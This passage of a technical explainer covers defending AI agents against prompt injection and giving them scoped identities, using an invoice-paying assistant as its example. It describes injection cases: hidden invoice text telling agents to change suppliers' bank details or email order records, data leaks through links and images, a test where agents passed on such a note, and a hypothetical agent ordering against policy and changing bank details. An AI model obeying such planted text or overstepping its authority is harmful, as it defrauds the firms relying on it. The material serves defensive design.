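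Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. The developer can keep out untrusted input by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or remove its access to sensitive data by running it in an environment that has none. The developer can also restrict outgoing communication by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

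Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on what the designer considers sensitive. An outgoing mail account may not seem sensitive if the assistant can't open the inbox, but anyone who controls the account can send customers false bank details in the firm's name.

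An agent that never acts can also mislead a person who relies on its answers. Meta says that the rule doesn't address false information in an agent's answers, which it considers a less serious outcome. It could be just as serious for the invoice firm. If hidden text makes the assistant report that an invoice matches its order, and the bookkeeper pays because of that report, the firm loses the money even though the assistant didn't make the payment.

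### Whether better models remove the problem

Meta offers its rule only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Willison describes an October 2025 test that suggests this was still far off. Fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, revising their attacks after each failure. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero for attackers. A good score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

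Models have improved since. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios on coding agents, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where software, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. This is a strong result, but even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 4% could still produce no successes. Real attackers also look for whatever the test left out. Willison doubts that auto mode could stop plausible instructions to install a malicious package, and he still prefers to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach. A firm that uses one of these models should see fewer successful attacks, but what it has let the agent read still determines how much harm a successful one can do.

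### Narrowing the read

The agent can't leak data it never sees, however badly the model behaves. The owner can start from the task, paying today's invoices if they match an order, and let the agent read only what that task requires.

The mail credential should cover only the accounts mailbox, and the host can limit searches to messages that have arrived since the last run. The order database lookup should return only the rows for the supplier that sent the invoice, and only the fields the comparison needs, such as the items, quantities and agreed price. It should leave out staff notes and profit margins.

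The limit on rows has to come from outside the model. If the model gives the supplier's name as an argument, hidden text can get it to give a different name. The host should instead take the sender's address from the mail server, which can check that a message came from the domain it claims, and look up the supplier that uses that address. A criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox will pass this check but will see only that supplier's orders.

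Limiting what an agent may read leaves some cases for a person to handle. For example, an invoice from a supplier's new address will match no orders, so the bookkeeper will have to deal with it. Limits that are too strict are also dangerous, because an agent that can't see the agreed price can't notice an inflated bill.

### Separating reading from authority

Some jobs require a model to read strangers' text at length. Willison's "dual LLM" pattern splits such jobs between two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and returns values but has no tools.

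Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the agent that acts gives more protection when less can pass between them. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent sends each report to a fresh model that holds no authority and asks whether the report describes a certain kind of fault. Ordinary code turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear", and only that word reaches the first agent. Text hidden in a report can still produce the wrong word, but a choice among three words carries less than two bits of information, too little to hold an instruction. *Twin Agent* (2026) allows somewhat more through, because the agent that explores untrusted material can send short hints to the one that acts.

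Splitting work among agents achieves much less if they can pass each other free text. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to handle a small firm's supplier invoices. One read the mail and could do nothing else. Others checked invoices against the firm's records, approved payments and made them, and a coordinator kept the bank's list of payees. Each agent satisfied the Rule of Two. Alhindi then sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account.

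In 23 of 40 runs the agents passed the note along until it reached the coordinator, and in seven the coordinator changed the supplier's account details. In one of those seven it also changed two other suppliers' details. The team had approved that day's payments using the old details, so no money went to the wrong account, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker.

Alhindi's remedy was to replace the mail-reading agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier and discards everything else. In 40 further runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. These were small tests with one email and one older model, GPT-4o mini, so the rates mean little for other systems. But the parser worked because it kept the note from every model, and that reason applies more generally. Alhindi also suggests checking a team before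 running it by drawing every path that text can take between agents. The team breaks the Rule of Two if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can act.

### Labels that follow the data

A parser is no help when the task is to summarise a customer's letter. Information-flow control lets software handle such text while keeping track of where it came from and who may see it. Each piece of data x carries two labels: W(x), the people who may have written it, and R(x), the people who may read it. When a program or model combines x and y, the result z gets these labels:

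W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

When an assistant combines two pieces of data, anyone who could have written either piece could have influenced the result, and only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose a firm's assistant reads an invoice that only the firm and supplier A may read, and an order that only the firm and supplier B may read. Only the firm may read a message based on both. If the model tries to email that message to supplier A, the host blocks it, whatever justification the model generates.

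Costa and colleagues define two policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. It may send information to a recipient only if the information's label permits that recipient to read it. Because a model can mix anything in its context into its output, the cautious assumption is that the output carries the labels of everything the model has read.

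The simplest way to apply this is to label the whole conversation. Once the model has read one untrusted email, the host treats the session as tainted and refuses later actions or sends them for approval. The Model Context Protocol post similarly suggests that the host tighten approvals after any tool returns untrusted data. This is easy to build, but it blocks a lot of legitimate work, since the invoice assistant does almost everything after reading an email.

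FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids much of this tainting. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To forward three emails to a colleague, the model can request them and then tell the messaging tool to send the variable, without reading the emails itself. If the task needs a summary, a quarantined model reads the variable and stores the summary in another variable. FIDES can also let the main model see a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, since one bit is unlikely to carry an attack, but the researchers left this feature out of their test.

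### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent realistic tasks in simulated software and hides an attacker's instructions in the data its tools return. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks, covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no defence, they counted 152 successful attacks. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against FIDES or against a simple agent that labels its whole conversation.

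The cost appears in the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | No defence | Whole conversation labelled | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES thus scored about 34 percentage points lower than an undefended agent, partly because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, and current models should do better still. Other losses will remain because the policies cause them by design. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an attack works.

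The zero also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm has no list of attacked fields and must work out for itself which fields outsiders can write to. However, an attacker can't defeat these policies with cleverer wording, because the policies depend on where the text came from.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model extracts values from untrusted text as the program runs. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and a policy for each tool uses that record to allow or refuse the call. For example, a policy could refuse a payment because the account number came from an email. *SPA* (2026)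 notes that the protection is only as good as the policies people write for each tool.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. They also found two leaks in its tracking. One arises because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns the variable a new value. Suppose a flag starts as true and the program sets it to false if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, that step never runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance is high. The other leak is in the code that retries a blocked program. CaMeL doesn't track that code, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

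Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, improves on CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its checks always on, Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with checks off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. They also gave a machine-checked proof that data can't escape its labels unless the program explicitly reclassifies it. The proof covers any program the model writes, but it doesn't show that the labels are right to begin with. *APPA* (2026) reports 64.2% to 91% of tasks completed and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, but it used other benchmarks, so its results aren't directly comparable with Randori's.

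Giving the agent only the functions that each task needs is a cruder method, but it also works surprisingly well. When Alhindi tested it on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of tasks instead of 68%, but with only 37 tasks that difference could be due to chance. These are best-case figures, because Alhindi took each list of functions from the benchmark's own solution to the task. About half of the attacks that still succeeded sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a legitimate bill. A label on the account number could stop those attacks.

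*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that when an organisation uses labels, confining sensitive tool calls to particular agents can leave more of the ordinary work unblocked.

### Restricting destinations

Willison considers sending data out to be the easiest of his three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which it released to ChatGPT users in June 2026. It limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, but hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers.

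To be safe, a list of permitted websites also has to specify which account the agent may use on each site. Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could by default contact only certain domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own file service, where anyone with an account can store files. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could get the agent to upload a user's files to the attacker's account there.

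An agent can leak information through its choice of links, even when each link looks harmless. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages would open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site that extracted a user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links the model followed. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

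Email has a similar problem. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and those messages could contain images stored on outside websites, so opening a message could send data to an attacker. An assistant that answers suppliers should therefore send plain text.

### A hidden request for order records

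Suppose a supplier's PDF invoice contains a hidden instruction to look up orders 1001 to 1060 and email the results to an "audit" address. The assistant could do this with the six tools as the first section describes them. The lookups are permitted reads, the email leaves from the firm's own address, and no payment limit applies. The recipient would learn what the firm pays its other suppliers.

| Remedy | What happens to the attack | Cost in normal work |
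|---|---|---|
| Lookup returns only the sender's own orders | The email contains nothing the supplier didn't already know | Bookkeeper handles invoices from unfamiliar addresses |
| Parser passes on four fields | No model reads the instruction | Bookkeeper handles unusual layouts and suppliers' questions |
| Replies need approval once the assistant has read an attachment | The email waits, and the bookkeeper can refuse it | Up to 40 approvals a month if every invoice gets a reply |
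| Labels record who may read each order | The host refuses to send the email | Somebody must label the data and deal with wrongly blocked replies |
| Replies go only to the address on the supplier's record | The email to the "audit" address fails | Somebody must update the record when a contact changes |

Restricting replies isn't enough by itself, because a dishonest supplier, or a criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox, can use the hidden instruction to request the records in an ordinary reply. Limiting the lookup to the sender's own orders prevents this. The two measures cost the firm little, and neither depends on the model detecting an attack. The parser gives stronger protection if suppliers use regular layouts and rarely write about anything else. For six tools and 40 invoices a month, a full labelling system is probably more work than it is worth.

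The firm can still use labels to find a better way to make the payment. A strict policy would block every payment that depends on a supplier's email, and making those payments is the assistant's whole job. Instead, the firm can take only the order number from the invoice and have the host fill in the price from the order and the account number from the supplier record. An invoice for a different amount goes to the bookkeeper. A forged invoice could then cause the firm to pay a genuine order early, but it couldn't change the recipient or the amount.

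## Giving an agent its own identity and part of a user's authority

Even if the host fills in the price and the account number, the bank has to know on whose authority a payment is made. The firm can arrange this in three ways. The assistant can act as the bookkeeper by using the bookkeeper's login, act for the bookkeeper under its own name, or act for the firm with its own permissions.

An agent that uses the bookkeeper's login is impersonating the bookkeeper, so services can't distinguish between them. Delegation gives the agent part of a principal's authority but keeps it identifiable as itself. In both cases the agent relies on user authority, which comes from a particular person. An agent that acts for the firm has system authority, which comes from the organisation and doesn't depend on any one employee.

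| Arrangement | Who the bank sees | Whose permissions apply | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts as the user | The bookkeeper | Everything the bookkeeper may do | Almost never |
| Agent acts for the user under its own name | The bookkeeper and the assistant | The part that both may use | Someone asks for a task and answers for it |
| Agent acts for the organisation | The assistant | Whatever the firm gave the assistant | Scheduled work that belongs to no one employee |

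Under delegation, a well-designed service allows only what passes three tests:

Allowed = U ∩ A ∩ G

U is what the user may do, A is the most the organisation lets this agent do for anyone, and G is the grant, the record of what the user has allowed the agent to do for this task. Suppose the bookkeeper may pay up to 10,000 euros, the firm limits the assistant to 500, and the bookkeeper has asked it to pay today's invoices. A payment of 312 euros for one of those invoices passes. A payment of 700 euros fails because of A, and a payment for last month's invoice fails because of G. If the bookkeeper loses the right to make payments, the assistant can no longer make them on the bookkeeper's behalf.

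An agent can use its own identity for some tools and a user's authority for others. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) makes this choice separately for each server used by an agent on Google's cloud. The agent runs one query with the employee's authority and uses its own identity for the company's data warehouse. A separate program, not the agent, sends email after someone approves the message.

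### Why impersonation is a poor default

People often let agents impersonate them because it requires no setup. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes handing personal and work passwords to agents as a common pattern. The agent then has all its user's permissions, including many the task doesn't need.

Impersonation also makes records unreliable. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows instructions on a web page and exports a customer list at 2 a.m. The company's logs show an employee with proper access running an ordinary export. An investigator may blame the wrong person, and a dishonest employee who did run the export can blame the agent. NIST considers this a particular problem for payments and health records, which need non-repudiation, meaning that people can't plausibly deny what they authorised.

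An agent may impersonate its user even if nobody gives it a password. Programmers often run coding agents on their own computers under their own accounts, so the operating system treats the agent's commands as the programmer's own. NIST suggests confining such an agent in a sandbox. A tool can also ask for a password partway through a task. MCP's elicitation feature asks the user for more information, but under MCP's rules, developers should not use it for anything sensitive.

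Some old services offer only a username and password. If a supplier's ordering site works this way, the firm can at least open a second account for the assistant, with as few rights as the site permits. The site still won't identify the account's user as a program, but the firm will be able to tell the assistant's orders from the bookkeeper's.

### Tasks that run while the user is away

Suppose the firm wants the assistant to process invoices at 3 a.m. The bookkeeper could consent in advance, and the host could keep a credential that renews the assistant's access each night. But the log would then show the bookkeeper making payments while asleep, and the job would stop when the bookkeeper left and the firm closed the account. Both outcomes are right for a personal task, such as sorting the bookkeeper's own mail, but not for the firm's routine work.

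For the firm's own jobs, the assistant should sign in as itself and use system authority. But this removes a safeguard, because no user's permissions limit what it can do. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose developers, short of time, let it use an existing service account (an account for a program rather than a person) with broad purchasing rights. Nobody is made responsible for the agent. Within two weeks it orders items against company policy, renews contracts at outdated prices and changes suppliers' bank details, which the finance system approves automatically.

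An agent with system authority therefore needs a new account with narrow limits and a named employee responsible for it. The firm could let the night-time account read invoices, look up orders and prepare payments but not send them. The bookkeeper would release the payments in the morning, under user authority.

### One agent with many users

Problems also arise when several people share an agent that has one powerful account. Suppose the invoice firm grows and puts its agent in the staff chat, with an account that can open every mailbox. A sales assistant asks what the new manager earns. The mail service checks whether the agent may read the payroll mailbox. It may, so the service returns the answer. The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

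The usual remedy is for the agent to present a separate token for each user, so that the mail service can apply that user's permissions. The host must also keep each user's conversations and stored notes separate from those of other users. Otherwise the agent may read a salary on the manager's behalf and later mention it to someone else, even though every token was correct.

Sometimes a team wants one agent with one set of permissions. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, administrators can choose which channels may reach a given system, according to Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026). This is simple to manage, but adding someone to a channel may also let them indirectly use whatever the agent can reach from it. Administrators who use this method should treat the channel's membership list as an access list.

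### OAuth, step by step

OAuth lets one program use part of a person's access to another service without learning the person's password. It has been in use for nearly two decades. It involves four parties. In the firm's case, these are the bookkeeper, the client (the part of the host that will use the access), the authorisation server that issues tokens, and the bank's tool server. The common version works as follows.

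1. **Request.** The client makes up a long random secret and computes a hash of it, a scrambled value that nobody can feasibly reverse. It then opens the authorisation server's page in the bookkeeper's browser. The web address includes the client's name, the hash and the scopes it wants. A scope is a label for a kind of access, such as `payments:create`.
2. **Consent.** The bookkeeper signs in on that page, so the password goes to the authorisation server and the client never sees it. The page lists the client and the scopes, and the bookkeeper agrees or refuses.
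3. **Code.** If the bookkeeper agrees, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a code that works once and expires quickly.
4. **Token.** The client sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorisation server. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from the first step, and returns an access token if they match.
5. **Use.** The client attaches the token to each request. The tool server checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, whether it was meant for this server and whether its scopes cover the operation.

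The third step uses a code because the browser is exposed, and another program on the computer might read the address that carries the code. A thief who copies the code still can't get a token without the secret, which never passed through the browser. This precaution is called PKCE, and MCP requires clients to use it.

OAuth also has a shorter flow, called the client credentials flow, for programs that work without a user. The program proves its own identity to the authorisation server and gets a token for whatever access an administrator has set up. There is no consent page because the organisation has already approved the access.

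Consent means little if a program requests too many permissions. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), agents tend to request every permission they might use. Cloudflare, a company that runs infrastructure for websites, now lets developers mark some scopes as optional, so a user can refuse them and still connect the program. For example, the bookkeeper might allow the assistant to read mail but not to delete it.

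Even a narrow scope describes a payment imprecisely, since `payments:create` covers both five euros and 5,000. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the client request permission for a specific payment, such as 312 euros to a particular account. NIST points to this extension as a way to address coarse scopes. It works only if the bank's software can interpret the details and enforces them.

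### Putting the user and the agent in one token

Ordinary OAuth identifies the client, which is a piece of software that may run several agents. If the firm's host runs an invoice assistant and a marketing assistant, both may present tokens with the same client name. RFC 8693, a January 2020 standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, provides a way to record which agent is acting.

The host sends the authorisation server two tokens, one that represents the bookkeeper and one that represents the assistant. It also names the service it wants to reach. The server applies its own rules and, if they allow the request, returns a new token. Decoded, a token for the bank's tool server might contain this:

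```json
{
  "iss": "firm-sign-in",
  "aud": "bank-tool-server",
  "sub": "bookkeeper",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" },
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634900
}
```

Each line is a "claim". `iss` names the server that issued the token, and `aud` (audience) names the only service that should accept it. `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the token carries, while `act` (actor) is the party using it. The last two claims give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, and in this token they are 15 minutes apart. The authorisation server signs the whole token, so the tool server can detect any change to it.

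The standard permits impersonation as well as delegation. An authorisation server can issue a token that names only the bookkeeper, which gives the bank no sign that an agent is involved. A vendor's statement that its product supports RFC 8693 therefore doesn't show that its tokens identify the agent, and a buyer should ask to see a decoded token.

Another claim, `may_act`, names a party that is allowed to become the actor. If the bookkeeper's original token contains `"may_act": {"sub": "invoice-assistant"}`, the authorisation server can accept an exchange by the invoice assistant and refuse one by the marketing assistant. Unlike `act`, which identifies the current actor, `may_act` records a permission that might never be used.

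Actors can also be nested. The tool server must not forward the assistant's token to the bank's internal payment system, but it can exchange it for one addressed to that system. The new token still has the bookkeeper as its subject, and its actor claim becomes:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "bank-tool-server",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the actors nested inside it are earlier ones, with the earliest innermost. RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors as history and forbids services from using them in access decisions. So the firm's payment system can record that the request began with the invoice assistant, but the standard doesn't allow it to apply a 500-euro limit for that reason. The tool server has to apply the limit, because it is the last service for which the assistant is the current actor.

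Nesting actors doesn't reduce anyone's authority. An authorisation server could add a second actor and leave the scope unchanged, so narrowing authority at each step requires a separate rule.

### Asking the user about a particular agent

Token exchange happens between servers, and the standard doesn't include a page where the user approves a particular agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposes adding one. Senarath, who works at the identity software company WSO2, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

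The client adds a field called `requested_agent` to the first step of the OAuth flow. The consent page can then show the bookkeeper the agent's name as well as the client and the scopes. The authorisation server ties the resulting code to that user, client and agent. Whoever redeems the code must also present an agent token, a credential that proves the agent's identity, and the server refuses if the token belongs to a different agent. The marketing assistant therefore could not take the invoice assistant's place just by stealing the code. The final token has the user in the `sub` claim, the agent in `act` and the client in `azp`.

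The draft is unfinished in ways that affect its security. In its overview, the agent redeems the code, but in its detailed steps, the client does so using the agent's token. If the client holds the agent's token, a compromised client can pose as any agent it hosts. The draft is meant to provide explicit consent, yet it says only that the authorisation server "may" display a consent page. Senarath also doesn't specify how the agent gets its token, though the rest of the design depends on it.

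A related design also builds on OAuth and its companion sign-in standard, OpenID Connect, and uses three separate tokens. A user token identifies the person, and an agent token identifies the agent and can describe what kind of system it is. A delegation token refers to both and sets out what the agent may do for that person and until when. Because the tokens are separate, a service can check the agent's identity before deciding whether to accept the delegation, and an auditor can examine each link. However, every service must add support for verifying the new tokens.

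That design would also let people state limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into access rules. The bookkeeper might type "pay regular suppliers, but nobody new". The software can get this wrong, for example by counting a supplier as regular after one invoice, so the bookkeeper should see the resulting list of suppliers before it takes effect.

### What MCP specifies

MCP uses OAuth and adds rules for clients and servers with no prior connection. When a client contacts a protected tool server without a token, the server refuses the request and returns the location of a document listing the authorisation servers it trusts. The client picks one and starts the OAuth flow. It must name the tool server it wants to reach, so that the authorisation server can issue a token that works only on that tool server. If a later call needs a scope that the token lacks, the tool server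 can name the missing scope and the client can ask the user for it then. This step-up authorisation lets the assistant start with permission to read and request permission to pay only when it needs to make a payment.

The current revision of MCP kept this structure. It refined the use of OAuth and OpenID Connect in six ways, according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now looks after MCP. The changes cover how clients discover servers, what clients must validate and how access works in long-running tasks.

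These rules secure the connection between a client and a server, but they don't require a token to name the agent. A firm can follow all of them and still have tokens that identify only the bookkeeper and the host. To include the assistant in its records, the firm needs an authorisation server that adds an `act` claim and tool servers that read that claim.

### Competing proposals

Several groups are trying to fill this gap. In October, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026), a consultant's account of the IETF's OAuth working group, described a series of meetings in which the group was re-examining some of OAuth's long-standing assumptions. Flanagan warns that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the group discusses it. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors renew it. A working group may then adopt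 the draft, and adopted drafts sometimes become standards after a year or more of changes.

Two unrelated proposals are called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, is a new protocol in which each agent signs its requests with its own cryptographic key, so it can contact a service that has never registered it. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, extends OAuth. As first published in 2025, it was for agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where the agent can't open a consent page. The agent collects identifying details in conversation and exchanges them for a token, and much of the design is meant to prevent a model from inventing details that match somebody else.

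The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) mostly describes how existing standards can fit together. It treats an agent as a workload, engineers' term for any running software that needs an identity, and combines workload identity with OAuth. It belongs to the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE).

The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) solves a narrower problem, which is that a company running hundreds of agents doesn't want an administrator to register each of them with each service. (In OAuth, a "grant" is whatever a client trades for a token, not a record of what the user allowed.) In *Workload Authorization Grant*, which Campbell (2026) wrote with engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and Defakto Security, the administrator configures a service once to trust the platform that runs the agents. The platform then gives each agent a signed statement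 of its identity. The agent presents the statement to the service's authorisation server, which applies its own policy and returns an access token.

Each agent has an identifier that the platform never reuses, so a new agent can't inherit the permissions of a deleted one. The authorisation server doesn't reject an agent merely because the agent is new to it, though its policy may give that agent no access. The arrangement concentrates trust in the platform, because someone who took control of its signing key could create statements for any of its agents. Every service that trusted the platform would then have to rely on its own policy to limit the damage.

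WAG covers agents that act on their own behalf, and Campbell leaves access on a user's behalf out of scope. WAG could supply the assistant's identity for the `act` claim but not the bookkeeper's authority for `sub`. WAG alone might be enough for the 3 a.m. job, which has no user.

Anthropic announced beta support for WAG on 8 December 2026. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the beta is public in Claude Tag and private in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. The monitoring company Datadog and the analytics company PostHog accept these grants in their MCP servers, and the pharmacy chain CVS Health uses them to connect agents to its internal MCP servers. Anthropic calls WAG an "open standard", and anyone may adopt it, but the IETF has not endorsed it. According to the draft of 2 November, five weeks before the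 announcement, the work is early and exploratory, and any part of it may be changed or withdrawn.

| Proposal | What it adds | Carries a user's authority? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of draft | The agent's name in OAuth's consent step | Yes | Individual draft; the May 2025 version expired on 3 November 2025 |
| AAuth (Hardt) | A new protocol with signed requests | Yes | Input to work at the OpenID Foundation |
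| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | An OAuth extension for agents without a consent page | Yes | Individual draft |
| AIMS | A way to combine existing standards | Yes, through OAuth | Draft in an IETF working group |
| WAG | A platform's guarantee of each agent's identity | No | Individual draft, in beta at Anthropic |

Some of the proposals in the table could be used together. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) separates the functions an agent system may need, including representing the agent's mission, establishing identities, supplying evidence for a decision and making the decision. WAG deals with identity and leaves policy to each service, so a company could use it within an arrangement like the one AIMS describes.

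The main disagreement is over whether to extend OAuth or replace it. Extending it is easier to deploy because most large services already run OAuth servers, and engineers have had years to find its weaknesses. But OAuth was designed for a person at a browser and a client the service already knew, and each extension that relaxes one of these assumptions adds complexity. A new protocol can be designed for agents the service doesn't already know, but it is of little use until services adopt it. A firm that needs something this year should use ordinary OAuth with token exchange, and keep its permission rules separate from the token format so it can change the format later.

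### NIST's position

NIST also favours building on existing identity standards. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposed a project to show how organisations could apply them to agents. Besides OAuth and MCP, the paper lists SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources.

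The August post is more definite, saying that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. NIST thinks organisations can meet many of their needs with existing delegation methods. It is less confident about consumers, because a shop has no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. Consumers will also go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is easy to use.

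NIST has not yet turned this position into a guide. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, offers a summary of them on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".) The centre now takes comments continuously instead of setting a deadline. The August post promised a sequel on design principles, which appeared on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Both are blog posts, and neither is binding. NIST has, however, finished its guidance on protecting access tokens, and issued the final version on 15 September (NIST, 2026).

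### What a log must record

A token that names both the user and the agent helps an investigator only if somebody keeps a record of its use. Suppose a supplier complains in March about a payment from December. The token has long expired, so the firm needs that record to trace the payment back to a person, an agent and a request.

| What to record | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| User | Bookkeeper | Whose authority the call used |
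| Agent and version | Invoice assistant, version 12, and the model it ran on | Which software chose the call |
| User's request | "Pay today's invoices if they match an order" | What the user asked for |
| Grant | Today's invoices, up to 500 euros each | What the user had allowed |
| Material read | Identifiers of the messages and attachments | What could have influenced the agent |
| Tool call | Send payment, 312 euros, with the account number | What the agent tried to do |
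| Decision | Allowed under the payment limit, no approval required | Which check let the call through |
| Result | Time and the bank's reference number | What actually happened |

For the 3 a.m. job, the first row should record that there was no user and list the employee responsible for the agent. Writing the bookkeeper's name there out of habit would defeat the purpose of giving the agent its own identity.

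No single party has all of this information. The host records the request and the material read, the authorisation server records the consent, and the bank records whether the money moved. The host should create a task number and pass it with each call, so that someone can later match the records. Without that number, the firm would have to match them by time and amount, which fails if the assistant pays two bills of 312 euros in the same minute. A log should store a token's identifier and never the token itself, because anyone who could read the log might use the token.

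A log should record the user's words and the agent's actions in separate fields. Andy Kotz, describing comments that two industry coalitions sent to NIST, calls for records that clearly distinguish human intent from agent execution. A log entry such as "bookkeeper requested payment of 312 euros" mixes the two, because the bookkeeper asked for matching invoices to be paid and the assistant chose the amount. If the assistant misread the invoice, the entry attributes its mistake to the bookkeeper.

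Booth and colleagues ask how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof. At a minimum, the host and the services should write the logs to storage that the agent's tools can't alter. An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of an attack, either by mistake or by following hidden instructions. The model's explanation of its actions may be worth keeping as a clue, but it is only more output from the same model and doesn't establish why the payment happened.

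### What identity cannot show

Suppose the firm does all of this, and then the invoice with the white text arrives. The assistant requests the 480-euro payment, and its token names the bookkeeper as subject and the invoice assistant as actor. Every identity check passes, because the bookkeeper did authorise the assistant and the assistant did make the request. Nothing in the token shows that the bookkeeper never meant to pay the fraudster.

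The firm is still better off than it would be with a shared password, but only after the money has gone. It can see that the assistant made the payment, find the attachment the assistant had just read, and cut off the assistant without locking out the bookkeeper.

Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A "purpose" field filled in by the model would not have stopped this payment, because a model that had treated the false instruction as genuine could have written "supplier invoice, new bank details". Evidence of what the user meant has to come from the user or from records that the attacker couldn't influence. If the bookkeeper had approved 312 euros to the account already on file, and the token had carried that amount and account instead of a general permission to pay, the bank's tool server could have compared them with the request and refused the 480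 euros.

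## Issuing, storing and revoking credentials

A token that permits only one payment of 312 euros to a known supplier is almost useless to a thief. Most credentials that agents use permit far more and last longer. The damage a stolen or misused credential can do depends on what people decide at five stages.

| Stage | What to decide | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Which service it works at, for which operations, for how long | One key with full access and no expiry date |
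| Store | Where the secret is kept and which programs can read it | A forgotten copy in a file, log or support ticket |
| Use | Whether possession alone is enough | A thief uses a copied token from another machine |
| Renew | What the holder must present to get the next token | A stolen renewal credential keeps producing new tokens |
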